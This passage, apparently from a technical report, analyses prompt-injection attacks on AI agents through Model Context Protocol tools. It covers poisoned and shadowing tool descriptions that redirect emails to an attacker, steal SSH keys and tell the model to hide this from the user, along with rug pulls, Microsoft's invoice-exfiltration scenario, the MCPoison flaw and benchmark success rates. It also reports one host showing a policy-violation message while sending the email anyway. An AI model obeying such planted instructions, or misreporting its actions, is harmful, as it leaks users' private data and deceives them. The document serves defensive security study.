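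Labeling tools by server helps only a little. Cursor, for example, puts the server's name in front of each tool's name, which lets the model tell two similar tools apart but does not restrict what a tool's description can contain. Li and Gao found that when two servers offered tools with the same name, Cursor ignored the label and called whichever tool came first in its list, even if the model had chosen the other. An email meant for a trusted server could therefore go to an untrusted one without any malicious instruction, if the untrusted server came earlier in the configuration file. This was a programming error in a 2025 version of Cursor, and Li and Gao reported their findings to the affected hosts.

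Preventing one server's text from influencing another's tools is harder, because users want servers to work together. MCP's designers want servers to be isolated but also easy to combine. A user might ask an assistant to read a settings file through one server and then use its contents to query a database through another.

Maloyan and Namiot tested how isolating servers from one another affects both attacks and ordinary tasks. With no restrictions, attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time and the agents completed 94.2% of their tasks. When the researchers blocked all data flow between servers, the attack success rate fell to 8.7%, but task completion fell to 61.8%. When the user was asked before data crossed between servers, attacks succeeded 31.7% of the time and the agents completed 87.4% of their tasks. The researchers used models from 2024, so these figures are better evidence of the trade-off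 than of current success rates.

Any agent that loads tools from several sources into one model's context has this weakness, with or without MCP. However, Maloyan and Namiot report that cross-server attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time through MCP and 19.7% when they connected equivalent tools directly. They attribute the difference to MCP's lack of isolation. But directly connected tools normally share a context too, so it remains unclear why the gap is so wide.

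### Tool shadowing

Tool shadowing is a form of tool poisoning in which one server's description changes how the model uses another server's tool. Invariant Labs demonstrated it in April 2025, in a second experiment with Cursor. The researchers connected the editor to a trusted server with a tool for sending email and a malicious server with a tool for adding numbers.

As before, the calculator's description began with an accurate sentence about addition, but the rest was about email. In it, the attacker claimed that the calculator had a side effect on the email tool, and that a technical problem with mail delivery meant every message now had to go to a particular address, which was the attacker's. The system would supposedly find the real recipient in the body of the message, and putting the real address in the usual field would crash the application. The description also included an instruction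 to the model not to mention any of this to the user.

Cursor's agent sent all the emails to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. It showed the change only in the arguments of the call. The false detail about the message body may have helped the attack, because it gave the model a reason to think the email would still reach the right person.

The attack did not require the user to add any numbers. The email server worked correctly when it received a valid request from its own client and sent the message. An operator checking its logs would have found an ordinary email from the user's own account.

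Invariant Labs also warned that an attacker could use shadowing to pass credentials from one server to another or to override a trusted server's rules. The email experiment demonstrated neither attack, but both would rely on the same shared context.

*MCP-DPT* (2026), a classification of MCP attacks and defences, calls this a "cross-origin violation". The term comes from web browsers, where an origin is roughly a single website. A browser normally prevents a page on one site from reading a user's data on another, such as their bank account in the next tab. It does this by tracking which site each piece of code came from and checking that before allowing access to data. A language model has no equivalent check, and its output does not show which part of the context led to it.

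Some forms of shadowing are harder to notice than a replaced recipient. In one variant listed in *MCP-38* (2026), another classification of attacks, the model adds a hidden recipient to an email. The intended recipient still receives the message, so neither they nor the sender has an obvious reason to investigate. The malicious text can also arrive in a tool call's result and affect later calls to other servers. *MCP-38* lists possible attacks but doesn't measure how often they work.

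An attacker can also get the model to send other tools' data to the malicious tool. In an example from *When MCP Servers Attack*, a tool's description instructs the model to call the tool after every other tool and give it their outputs, supposedly for a security check. If the model complies, the attacker receives whatever the user's other servers return, such as database records or the text of a file. This breaks the architects' principle that servers should not "see into" each other, even though no server has contacted another, because the model copies the data between them.

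### How far the email attack carries over

Li and Gao repeated the email attack with a shorter description. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in Cursor, Windsurf and Cline. They also tested Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Desktop, which did not support the other two models. They ran each of the ten combinations of host and model five times.

The attack worked in Cursor, Windsurf and Cline in most settings. The only reported failure was with GPT-4o in Windsurf. As in the original experiment, the model put the attacker's address in the recipient field and the host made the call without checking the address. Every host except Cline hid the details of a call by default and showed a short summary. Users of those hosts saw confirmation that the email had been sent, with no sign that it had gone to someone else.

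Claude Desktop behaved differently. In some runs it blocked the call and displayed a message that the request appeared to violate its usage policy. In others it displayed the same message but sent the email anyway, so a user who believed the message would think nothing had left the machine.

Five runs are too few to give a reliable success rate, and Li and Gao present them only as evidence that the attack is feasible. The runs do show that hosts from different companies, running models from three developers, shared the weakness Invariant Labs found in Cursor. The models and hosts have changed since then.

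Li and Gao place much of the blame on the hosts, which carried out whatever call the model produced. This seems fair for the email attack. The host had a record of the recipient the user had stated, but the model's call contained a different address. A program could compare the two without judging whether a description was malicious. Many other cases are less simple. If a user writes "send this to the team", there is no stated address to compare, and the model has to find one in its context.

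### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate permissions for someone who lacks them. The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the story of a compiler that had permission to write to the directory where the system kept its billing records. The compiler also let users choose a file for its debugging output. A user who had no permission to change the billing file gave the compiler that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records.

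In the calculator attack, the AI assistant is the deputy. The stranger has no account on the programmer's computer and cannot open the SSH key, so they put a request for it in the tool's description. The assistant can open the key through a local file server or the editor's built-in file tool, because both run under the programmer's account. Li and Gao note that desktop hosts inherit the privileges of the person who installs them, which gives them wider access than a chatbot on a web page.

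On Linux and macOS, the permissions on a private SSH key normally let only its owner's account read it, and the standard SSH program refuses to use a key that other accounts can read. When the model calls the file tool, the operating system checks which account the tool runs under, finds that it is the programmer's, and opens the file. This is correct under its rules, since the programmer may well want an editor to open files in the home directory. The rules protect the key from other people who use the same computer, but they don't distinguish between a read that the programmer wanted and one that a stranger's text caused.

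The second half of the theft, sending the key to the calculator server, also passes the usual checks. The programmer has already connected the editor to that server, and a call with a text argument is normal traffic on the connection. A firewall that permits the connection will usually permit the call. Encryption doesn't prevent the theft either, because it only protects the key from interception and tampering on its way to the stranger.

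One traditional remedy for a confused deputy is to make the person who asks for an action supply the permission for it. In Hardy's example, the compiler would have tried to open the debugging file with the user's own permissions and failed. This remedy is hard to apply to an AI assistant, because a call to a file tool contains the tool's name and the file's path but nothing to show why the model made it. Adding the name of the person the model is working for would not help, because the model was working on the programmer's request and the call would carry the programmer's name. A useful record would have to show that the stranger's description led to the call, and software cannot simply read that from the model's output.

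The official MCP security guidance also uses the term for an MCP server that acts as a go-between for an outside service. If the outside service has stored the user's earlier approval of the go-between, an attacker can send the user a specially made link that skips the approval page and gives the attacker access in the user's name. In *Why MCP security is different*, a post on a consultant's blog, Schneider uses the term for a server that acts with high privileges without knowing which user sent the request. In both cases the deputy is a server and better identity checks can help, whereas in the calculator attack every identity is already correct.

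An attacker may find it easier to misuse the host's built-in tools than another server's tools. Li and Gao compared poisoned descriptions aimed at built-in tools, such as file access, with others aimed at server tools. Across ten combinations of host and model, attacks on built-in tools succeeded in 42 of 50 runs, compared with 30 of 50 for server tools. In Claude Desktop, attacks on built-in tools succeeded in five runs and attacks on server tools in one. Li and Gao suggest that models are more cautious with tools from servers. This explanation is tentative because the two groups of attacks also had different aims, and GPT-4o in Windsurf showed the opposite pattern. Still, a user who limits which servers can read files may overlook the editor's built-in file tool.

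### A malicious server on the user's own machine

A malicious server that the user installs locally doesn't need another server's permissions, because its own code can normally open the SSH key and send it over the network. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* says that a user who runs a malicious server has already let it execute any code. The policy adds that the standard input and output connection "is not a sandbox", meaning that the connection does not restrict what the server can do.

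A local server can steal files before the model is involved. *When MCP Servers Attack* describes how a local server's startup code runs on the user's machine as soon as the host launches the server, even if the user has not typed a request and the host has not loaded a tool description.

For this reason, a defence against one attack may not stop the other. A model that refused every malicious instruction would keep the key from the remote calculator, but not from a local program that never consults the model. The remote attack leaves a record in the conversation of one call that read the key and another that passed it on. After a direct theft by a local server, the conversation may show only a correct sum, so an investigator would have to look at what the program itself did. A scan of the software installed on the computer might find the local server's file-reading code, but it would find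 nothing for the remote calculator, whose code is elsewhere.

The distinction mostly disappears if the user confines the local server. The official guidance recommends that hosts run local servers in a sandbox with little access to files or the network. Like the remote calculator, a malicious server inside a working sandbox cannot open the key itself, but it can write a description that leads the model to fetch it. If the sandbox also blocks the network, the server can receive the key but cannot send it out, so the attacker would need another tool to do that.

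A sandbox only helps if its settings are sound, and the server's developer often writes the installation instructions. *When MCP Servers Attack* gives the example of a server that runs in a container, a common way to isolate a program from the rest of a computer. The settings in its installation instructions share the user's entire disk with the container. A user who copies them may believe the server is isolated even though it can read every file on the disk.

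### Three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a simple test for whether an attacker could steal data through an AI agent. The danger arises when an agent combines three things:

- **Private data:** the agent can read information that the attacker wants and cannot reach.
- **Untrusted content:** text or images that an attacker controls can enter the model's context.
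- **External communication:** the agent can send information to a place where the attacker can collect it.

The theft requires all three conditions. Private data gives the attacker something worth stealing, and untrusted content is the attacker's means of giving the model instructions. Without external communication, the model may still read the data and even put it in a harmful call, but the attacker never receives it.

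Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of attack, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Slack. In almost all of them, the company fixed the problem quickly, usually by blocking the way data could be sent out. A company can do this when it controls every tool in its product. With MCP, users combine tools from different developers, none of whom knows what else is connected. Willison therefore argues that users have to avoid the combination themselves.

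An untrusted remote server supplies two of the three conditions. Its tool descriptions and results are untrusted content, and calls to its tools provide a way to send data out because their arguments go to the server's operator. Any tool that reads the user's files can supply the third condition, private data.

| Connected tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
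| Editor's file-reading tool | Yes | Only if a file contains a stranger's text | No |
| Stranger's remote calculator | No | Yes, in descriptions and results | Yes, in the arguments of calls |
| Email server that reads and sends | Yes | Yes, in incoming mail | Yes, in outgoing mail |
| GitHub server with access to private code | Yes | Yes, in public comments | Yes, in proposed changes |

The calculator is itself a route to the attacker, so data can escape even if a programmer disconnects the email tool and blocks the assistant from browsing the web. Disconnecting the calculator would remove two conditions, provided that no other tool supplies them.

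A call to a trusted remote server does not by itself meet the third condition, because the server's operator isn't trying to steal the arguments it receives. The call does meet the condition if the server passes the arguments to someone else, as Kosman's weather tool did, or publishes them where an attacker can look. According to Willison, data could leave through any tool that makes a web request, loads an image or offers the user a link to click.

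The first condition also covers private text that is already in the context. In the email experiment, the private data was the message the user had just asked the assistant to send. A session with no file tool can therefore still meet all three conditions.

A single server can also meet the conditions for this kind of attack. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues (bug reports and comments that anyone can write), read private code, and create pull requests, which propose changes to a project. Researchers showed that an attacker could put instructions in a public issue and get private information back in a pull request. The server's operator was honest, and the user did not have to connect anything else.

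Willison writes that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent that combines all three conditions. The experiments in Cursor support this, but in Huang and colleagues' later tests several applications refused a nearly identical request for files. The conditions are better treated as making theft possible than as predicting it. They also cover only theft. An attacker who wants to delete files needs untrusted content and a tool that can delete, but not a way to send data out. Blocking outgoing data would not have stopped the assistant from deleting files in the ContextCrush demonstration.

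### Why the risk belongs to the session

Different tools can supply the three conditions, so inspecting one tool by itself cannot show whether it is safe to use. In a March 2026 post, the maintainers of Model Context Protocol described the risk as "a property of the session, not of any single server". A session is one period of work in which the model has a particular set of tools and a shared context. They give the example of a tool that searches the user's email, which may or may not be dangerous depending on what else the agent can do.

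At first, the programmer's editor has a file-reading tool and no connected servers. The session includes private data, but no text from strangers and no way to send them anything. Connecting the calculator server adds both, so all three conditions now hold. A review of the file tool from the day before would still be accurate because the tool hasn't changed, but it can now be used to steal files.

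Connecting another server can supply a condition the attack was missing, but it doesn't remove one that is already present. A trusted database server would give the calculator's operator more data to steal. A trusted email server would add another way to send data out, and incoming mail would let other strangers send text to the model. A user who judges each server separately could approve all of them for good reasons and never consider the combination. The maintainers write that most hosts do little to help, since they treat installing a server as the sign that the user trusts it and make no further distinctions.

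Maloyan and Namiot tested sessions with different numbers of servers, always including one that the attacker controlled. The attack succeeded 47.8% of the time with only the malicious server, 58.4% with two servers, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. The increase fits the argument, because each added server gives the attacker more tools to misuse. But the type of server should matter more than the number. Adding one server with access to a company's documents could expose far more private data than adding four that only convert units.

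Built-in tools can also meet these conditions. Many coding assistants can run shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. An assistant with an unrestricted shell can read private files and send them over the internet, so it meets two of the three conditions before the user connects any server. Any untrusted text then meets the third. The maintainers cite a demonstration in which that text was the description of a Google Calendar event. A calendar server passed the description to the model, which also had a tool for running code on the user's machine. The calendar server worked as intended, and the attacker only had to write an event.

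The conditions also don't have to arise at the same moment. A settings file that the assistant opened in the morning may still be in the context when the user asks it to add some numbers in the afternoon. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), warns that long-lived or overlapping contexts can leak or blend information across tasks.

A server's text may remain in a conversation after the user disconnects the server. Li and Gao removed servers and then continued earlier conversations in the same four hosts. In some runs, the model tried to use a removed tool that it found in the conversation's history. None of the hosts checked whether the tool still existed, so they attempted the call, which failed. The test didn't involve stolen data, but it shows that text from a removed server can still affect the model. A malicious result could persist in the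 same way, so a user who disconnects a suspicious server should also start a new conversation.

The same tools on the same computer can be much safer in separate sessions. Suppose the programmer uses the calculator in a program that has no file access and no confidential text, and keeps the file tool in an editor with no untrusted servers. Neither session then meets all three conditions, though the key could still leak if the programmer pasted it into the calculator's session. Users have to arrange this separation themselves because most hosts start every configured server whenever they open, as *When MCP Servers Attack* observes.

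## What the user approves, and what can change afterwards

Most hosts give the user some chance to refuse before an untrusted server's tool runs. Using the calculator involves three decisions: whether to install the server, whether to accept its tool descriptions, and whether to allow a particular call with particular arguments. Hosts often combine these decisions, so a programmer who clicks "Approve" when first connecting a server may make all three with enough information for only one.

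### Three decisions and what each can catch

Installing a local server lets someone else's program run on the user's computer. The user can check who publishes the program and what command starts it. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance gives an example of a startup command that launches a package and also sends the user's private SSH key to an outside address. A programmer who saw the full command could refuse it. A remote server has no command to inspect, only a web address and perhaps a login page. In both cases, the user usually decides whether to approve the server before seeing any tool descriptions, because the host fetches them from the running server.

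A user who reviews the tool descriptions sees the same text that the model will read. This is the best chance to catch the poisoned calculator, because a person can see that adding two numbers doesn't require an SSH key. Review matters even more for tool shadowing, because the model may never call the poisoned tool, in which case the host never prompts the user about it again. But reviewing descriptions won't catch a server that puts its malicious instructions in an error message instead.

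A user who reviews each call can catch an attack wherever the instructions came from, because the stolen text or the wrong recipient has to appear in the arguments. In the calculator attack, the programmer may have to approve two calls, one to open the private key and another to send the calculator two numbers and a long block of text. The first is easier to judge because the file path is short and the programmer knows that adding two numbers doesn't require a private key. Refusing the second still keeps the key from the stranger, but by then the key is in the context and the model could send it another way.

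None of these decisions covers what a tool returns. The user approves a call before the server replies, and in the specification's message flow the client passes the reply to the model without further approval.

### What the specification requires

In MCP's specification, words such as "must" and "should" have their formal meaning only when written in capitals. "MUST" marks an absolute requirement, and "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that developers may set aside if they have a good reason and understand the consequences.

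The July 2026 rules on calls are mostly recommendations. According to the Model Context Protocol's tools page, a person SHOULD always be able to refuse a tool call. Clients SHOULD also show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server, with the stated purpose of avoiding malicious or accidental exfiltration. This advice applies directly to the calculator attack, since the key is one of the inputs, but a host that hides the inputs does not violate an absolute requirement.

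A draft of the specification's overview seems stricter. It states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". The "must" is in lower case, so this is a principle and not a formal requirement. The same draft states that MCP cannot enforce such principles at the protocol level. The protocol governs messages between clients and servers, and a `tools/call` request does not show whether a person approved the call.

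The rule on annotations is firmer. Clients MUST treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. One annotation marks a tool as read-only, and a host can use it to decide whether to skip the confirmation dialog. If hosts trusted every server's annotations, the calculator's operator could remove the dialog by marking the tool read-only. When developers first discussed annotations, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. The compromise, according to Model Context Protocol, was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. The rule therefore depends on how a host decides which servers to trust. Most hosts treat a server as trusted once the user installs it, so a user who installs the calculator may also be vouching for its annotations.

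The strictest consent rules apply to installation. A client that offers one-click setup of a local server MUST show the exact command in full, identify the operation as potentially dangerous, and get the user's explicit approval. When developers proposed this requirement in the Model Context Protocol's *MCP client security requirements for local server*, Visual Studio Code and Cursor already had consent dialogs. The rule wouldn't help with the remote calculator, which doesn't run a command on the programmer's machine.

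The tools page has no equivalent rule for accepting descriptions. Applications SHOULD make clear which tools they expose to the model, but a list of tool names would arguably satisfy this.

The tools page also does not require a host to ask for consent again when a description changes, though a host can choose to. The page allows a server's set of tools to change over time. Its diagram of an update shows the server's notification, the client's new request and the updated list, with no step for the user. For the July revision, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists new rules for caching tool lists and for subscribing to notices of changes, but none for asking the user again.

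### Why confirmation fails in practice

An approval dialog can protect users only if they see the relevant text. Invariant Labs warned in April 2025 that users typically saw a simplified version of a tool's description while the model received the full description. Cursor's dialog also did not show the SSH key being passed in the tool's arguments, even in its extended view, so a user who opened the details would still have missed the theft.

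Even a dialog that shows every parameter can hide part of a long value. In their November 2025 tests, Huang and colleagues found that Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every parameter, but users had to scroll sideways to read the complete values. The visible area has room for two small numbers but not for a private key. A tool description can also contain text that reaches the model but does not appear on a reviewer's screen.

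Repeated permission requests make careful reading less likely. A coding assistant may ask many times in an afternoon, nearly always for something harmless, and its user gets into the habit of agreeing. Huang and colleagues call this approval fatigue. They assume it in their threat model but did not measure it, so their work doesn't show how often a user would approve a call containing the stolen key. The calculator attack suits this habit because the dialog appears just after the programmer has asked for a sum and expects the calculator to run.

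Some users don't see a confirmation dialog at all. According to Model Context Protocol's maintainers, developers who build autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing instead. A host may also approve certain tools automatically, such as those that a trusted server annotates as read-only. This can help the attacker even when the annotation is accurate. A file-reading tool is read-only because opening the SSH key changes nothing on the disk, but the annotation doesn't indicate whether the key's contents are secret. If the host skips confirmation for the file read, the user sees only the request with the long block of text, which is the harder of the two to judge.

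### Seven applications compared

Huang and colleagues also compared how seven applications let users inspect and control tool calls. They tried four attacks on each. Two used the addition tool that requests private files and the logging tool described as having the highest priority. The third used a bank balance tool whose description included instructions for the model to print a "Click here" link that led to an attacker's website and included the user's account number. The fourth used instructions for the model to download and run a script from the internet before changing a setting.

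The table combines their ratings of each application's features with the outcomes of the four attacks. As before, "partial" means that the attack met warnings or limits.

| Application | Visibility of arguments | Checks descriptions automatically | Warns about risks | Outcomes of four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Partial | No | Yes | 3 prevented, 1 partial |
| Cline | High | Partly | Yes | 3 prevented, 1 succeeded |
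| Continue | Partial | No | Partly | 3 prevented, 1 partial |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Partly | Partly | 3 prevented, 1 partial |
| Claude Code | Partial | No | Partly | 3 prevented, 1 partial |
| Langflow | Low | No | Partly | 1 prevented, 3 partial |
| Cursor | Low | No | No | 4 succeeded |

The two applications with the lowest visibility also had the worst outcomes, but this does not show that better dialogs would have improved those outcomes. Huang and colleagues attribute many of the successful defences to the model's refusal, and when the model refuses, the user has nothing to approve. Cursor's default mix of models complicates the comparison further. The visibility ratings are also rough, since Cline was rated "high" even though its users had to scroll sideways.

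The link attack gives clearer evidence that the interface matters. Gemini CLI and Claude Code run in a text terminal, where the researchers found that the model could not disguise a link's destination. Continue displayed the disguised link, but users could see the real address by hovering over it. Cursor showed only "Click here", without the address users needed to decide whether to click.

The script attack is weaker evidence of a hidden theft, because a user who has asked for a script to run has already made part of the decision. Cursor and Cline downloaded and ran the script when explicitly instructed to, though both rejected addresses with obviously suspicious names.

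Huang and colleagues report attack success rates from 0% in Claude Desktop to 100% in Cursor. The 0% is hard to reconcile with their own rating of "partial" for the logging attack, where Claude Desktop did not run the tool automatically but could still call it if asked. Because there were only four attacks, one such judgement can change a percentage substantially, so the individual outcomes are more useful.

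### The rug pull

Even a user who reads everything can approve only the text that exists at the time. In a rug pull, a tool becomes malicious after the user has approved it.

Suppose the calculator is harmless when the programmer connects it on Monday. Its description contains only "Add two numbers", and its schema has two number fields. The programmer reads the whole definition, approves the server, and tells the editor to allow this tool in future without asking.

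On Thursday the stranger adds a text field to the schema and an instruction to fill it with the programmer's private SSH key. The stranger makes both changes on their own machine, so the programmer has no update to install and no files change on the programmer's computer.

The editor receives the new definition the next time it requests the tool list. Each list comes with a period during which the client may treat it as fresh, five minutes in Model Context Protocol's example. If the client needs the list after that, it sends another `tools/list` request. A server can also notify subscribed clients that its tools have changed, which leads them to discard their stored copies at once, but the notification doesn't describe the change. Servers may change a list before it expires, and Model Context Protocol's *TTL for list results* recommends that those offering notifications send one when they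 do. A malicious server can ignore that advice and wait for the next routine request.

The host now puts the new definition in the model's context. If the host doesn't compare this text with what the programmer approved, the change doesn't trigger a new approval request. On Friday, the programmer asks for a sum, and the model reads the key and passes it to the calculator. Monday's permission still covers the calculator call, so the programmer may not see the new field.

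Invariant Labs described this weakness in April 2025 and compared it with public package indexes, where an attacker can publish a harmless program and add malicious code later. A local MCP server can also change this way when the user installs a new version. The change may not come from the person the user trusted, since anyone who takes over the server or the developer's account can edit the description. Invariant Labs also pointed out that a rug pull can introduce tool shadowing, which works even if the altered tool never runs.

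Asking for consent after every change would close this gap, but users would see more prompts. Honest developers correct mistakes in their descriptions and add features, and a user who has to approve every small edit will soon stop reading the prompts. A host could reduce the burden by showing which words are new. Invariant Labs recommended pinning, in which the client checks each description against a stored fingerprint of the approved version. This detects a change, but someone still has to decide whether the new text is acceptable.

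### Microsoft's invoice scenario

In June 2026, Microsoft's Incident Response team described an attack pattern that shows how a rug pull could unfold in a company's finance department. Microsoft reports that researchers or defenders observed the underlying techniques in 2026 against a growing range of business agents, but it declined to disclose details of any affected organisation. The scenario helps explain the attack, but outsiders can't check it against a known theft.

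In the scenario, a finance team builds an agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for creating AI agents, to help analysts with supplier invoices. The agent connects to a database of approved suppliers, to Outlook, and to another company's MCP server that checks bank details against an outside database. The team's service owner reviews and approves the third-party server, but nobody carries out a separate security review.

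Later, a developer pushes an update to the third-party server. The tool's name and the summary shown to users stay the same, but the description the model reads now includes an instruction for the agent to retrieve the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarise them, and attach the result to its request as an additional parameter. The stated reason is that the server needs the information for fraud checks.

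The agent picks up the new description automatically. Microsoft calls this stage "silent re-trust" and says it occurs only in configurations where a changed description doesn't trigger another approval. An analyst then asks a routine question about one supplier. The agent collects the thirty invoices and sends the summary along with the bank details. The server replies that the details are valid and copies the summary to an address the attacker controls.

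Every step passes its checks. The service owner approved the server, the database query runs with the analyst's own permissions, and the company already allows connections to the server's address. The agent is a confused deputy, as in the calculator attack. The analyst sees a sensible answer, and Microsoft warns that the default settings may not raise an alert.

The service owner's original decision may well have been reasonable, since the description was harmless at the time. The failure came later, when the description changed and nobody reviewed the new text. Rechecking the tool's name and summary would not have helped, because neither had changed. Microsoft recommends that companies review changes to tool descriptions as strictly as changes to an agent's system prompt, at least for critical agents, because both can redirect what the agent does.

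The analyst might also have caught the theft if a prompt before the call had shown the extra parameter in full. Having asked about one supplier, the analyst would have reason to question a summary of thirty unpaid invoices. Microsoft recommends human approval for actions with serious consequences, such as access to financial data. But an analyst who handles invoices all day would see that prompt constantly, and a summary of invoices looks much less out of place in a finance tool than an SSH key does in a calculator.

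### A changed command in Cursor

A flaw found in Cursor in 2025 shows the same gap between approval and later behaviour, although it didn't involve a tool description. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), who work for the security company Check Point, named it MCPoison. Their report, *CVE-2025-54136*, takes its title from the flaw's number in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

Cursor can read a project's MCP settings from a file in the project's folder. Each entry has a name, a command that starts a local server, and the arguments for that command. When Cursor first found an entry, it asked the user for approval. It tied that approval only to the entry's name, so it did not ask again if the command or its arguments later changed.

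Programmers often share a project's files through a repository, so anyone who could edit those files could easily exploit the flaw. An attacker could add an entry with a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command with a malicious one while keeping the entry's name. Once the colleague's copy of the project updated, Cursor ran the new command without a warning, and did so again each time the colleague opened the project. Charikov and colleagues used this in a demonstration to gain continuing remote access to the victim's machine.

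The attacker needed more access than the calculator's operator has. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-54136*, a Croatian copy of the public record, an attacker had to be able to change either the victim's active branches of a shared repository or files on the victim's machine. A repository used this way also had to contain an MCP server the victim had already approved. The flaw affected Cursor up to version 1.2.4. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) gives its severity as 7.2 out of 10, which counts as high.

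Charikov and colleagues reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. When the researchers tested the new version, any change to an MCP configuration, even one added space, triggered a new approval request.

MCPoison and a rug pull both exploit an approval that remains in force after the approved item has changed. In MCPoison, the attacker replaced a command that Cursor ran directly, so the attack didn't depend on a model's behavior. In a rug pull, the attacker changes text that the model reads, and the theft succeeds only if the model follows it.

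Cursor's settings file records how to reach the remote calculator, but the calculator's description arrives separately, in the reply to `tools/list`. The stranger who controls the calculator can therefore rewrite the description without changing the file. If Cursor checked only the file for changes, it would not ask the programmer to approve the new description.

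## How often the attack succeeds in tests

A poisoned tool description can take files only if a model acts on it. Researchers report how often this happens as an attack success rate, the share of valid test runs in which the attack meets their own definition of success. Some count a run as a success once the model generates the harmful call, while others also check whether data reached a server they control. Published rates for tool poisoning range from 0.4% to more than 99%, depending on the model, the attack text and the definition of success.

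### The 2025 baseline

MCPTox, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in 2025, is the usual point of comparison. Its 1,348 test cases combine poisoned tools with 353 legitimate ones from 45 real servers. The team tested 20 model settings. They counted a model with a reasoning mode, in which it writes out intermediate steps before answering, as two settings, one with the mode on and one with it off.

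The average attack success rate was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 70.9% and Microsoft's Phi-4 at 70.2%. The lowest was 5.1%, for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B with reasoning off. Parameter tampering, such as changing an email's recipient, succeeded 46.7% of the time on average. The explicit-trigger attacks succeeded 36.7% of the time, and the implicit-trigger attacks on other tools succeeded 26.7% of the time.

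Models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. Wang and colleagues argue that safety training mostly targets harmful content, whereas these attacks consist of ordinary calls to trusted tools. When an attack failed, the model had usually carried out the user's request as if the malicious text were absent, so a better-written instruction may well work on the same model.

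MCPTox records only the calls a model generates, so its 36.5% figure measures how often the researchers could steer a model, not how often they could take a file.

### A test that ran the tools

In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tried 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in 12 frameworks and let the tool calls run. One of the 12 was OpenAI's plain API, included as a baseline. Of the 9,720 combinations, they skipped 268, mostly because some frameworks did not support GPT-5.5, and another 237 ended in errors. The attack succeeded in 2,113 of the remaining 9,215 runs, or 22.9%.

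The researchers sorted these successes by the strength of the evidence. The strongest was the planted secret arriving at their recording server.

| Evidence in the run | Runs | Share of successes | Share of all evaluated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secret reached the recording server | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| A request reached the server without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The model made a harmful call, but no request reached the server | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |
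| All successes | 2,113 | 100% | 22.9% |

Verified theft occurred in 2.8% of evaluated runs, about an eighth of the headline rate. This is a minimum because it excludes the 1,067 runs with calls to the malicious server's own tools, and a real attacker could have read those calls. If all of them had contained the secret, the rate would have been 14.3%, so the true rate for this experiment is probably between 2.8% and 14.3%.

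The fall from 36.5% in MCPTox to 22.9% here is not evidence that models have improved, because the two teams used different models and attacks and defined success differently. Shaikh and Montaruli required the host to dispatch the call, which Wang and colleagues did not. But Shaikh and Montaruli also counted calls to the attacker's own tools as successes, while Wang and colleagues recorded them as failures. Without those 1,067 runs, the 2026 rate would be 11.4%.

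An average success rate also depends on which attacks the researchers include and how many of each. Instructions disguised with unusual characters failed in all 209 runs. Descriptions that presented the theft as a compliance step in Chinese or German succeeded 66.0% of the time. Shaikh and Montaruli take this as a sign that safety training is weaker outside English.

### Why most frameworks gave the same result

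The attack's success rate was between 23.4% and 26.1% in nine of the twelve frameworks. These nine included the plain OpenAI interface, at 25.3%, so adding a framework generally made little difference. This is consistent with Shaikh and Montaruli's code audit, which found that no framework checked the tool descriptions it passed on for suspicious instructions.

Two frameworks had lower rates, though neither was designed to stop this attack. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6%. It refuses to register two tools with the same name, and in 14 of the 45 scenarios the malicious server copied the name of a legitimate tool, so 250 runs ended before the model had read anything. The researchers scored these runs as resistant. Without them, the attack succeeded in 123 of 492 runs (25.0%), in line with the other frameworks. The rule helps against an attacker who copies a name, but an attacker can avoid it by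 choosing a new one.

AG2 had the lowest attack success rate, 4.6%. The part of AG2 that executes tool calls rarely completed the outgoing request, and nothing from an AG2 run reached the recording server. In 24 of the 37 successful attacks on AG2, the model only read the planted file. But the models still generated the harmful calls, so Shaikh and Montaruli warn developers not to choose AG2 as a hardened framework.

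The attack succeeded most often against a third framework, smolagents, at a rate of 34.4%. Smolagents presents tools to the model as Python code, with the description as the code's documentation. The researchers suggest that models trained to resist attacks in ordinary tool definitions are less resistant to attacks in this form.

The choice of framework matters more for some models than the averages suggest. For Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the attack's success rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar frameworks, compared with a median variation of 10.2 points per model. A developer who has already chosen a model may therefore still be able to reduce the risk by comparing frameworks.

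Success rates can differ much more between finished applications. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MCPSECBENCH*, tried 17 kinds of attack on Claude Desktop, OpenAI's platform and Cursor, with 15 trials of each. Prompt injection never succeeded in Claude Desktop and always succeeded in Cursor. However, the two applications ran different models, and the malicious content in this test was in the user's prompt, not in a tool description. With only 15 trials, an attack with a true success rate of 18% would also still fail every time in about 5% of such tests.

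### Differences between models

The choice of model made a far larger difference. These are Shaikh and Montaruli's results for each model across all the frameworks.

| Model | Developer | Successful attacks / evaluated runs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2 / 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8 / 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 10 / 527 | 1.9% |
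| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 19 / 534 | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 22 / 534 | 4.1% |
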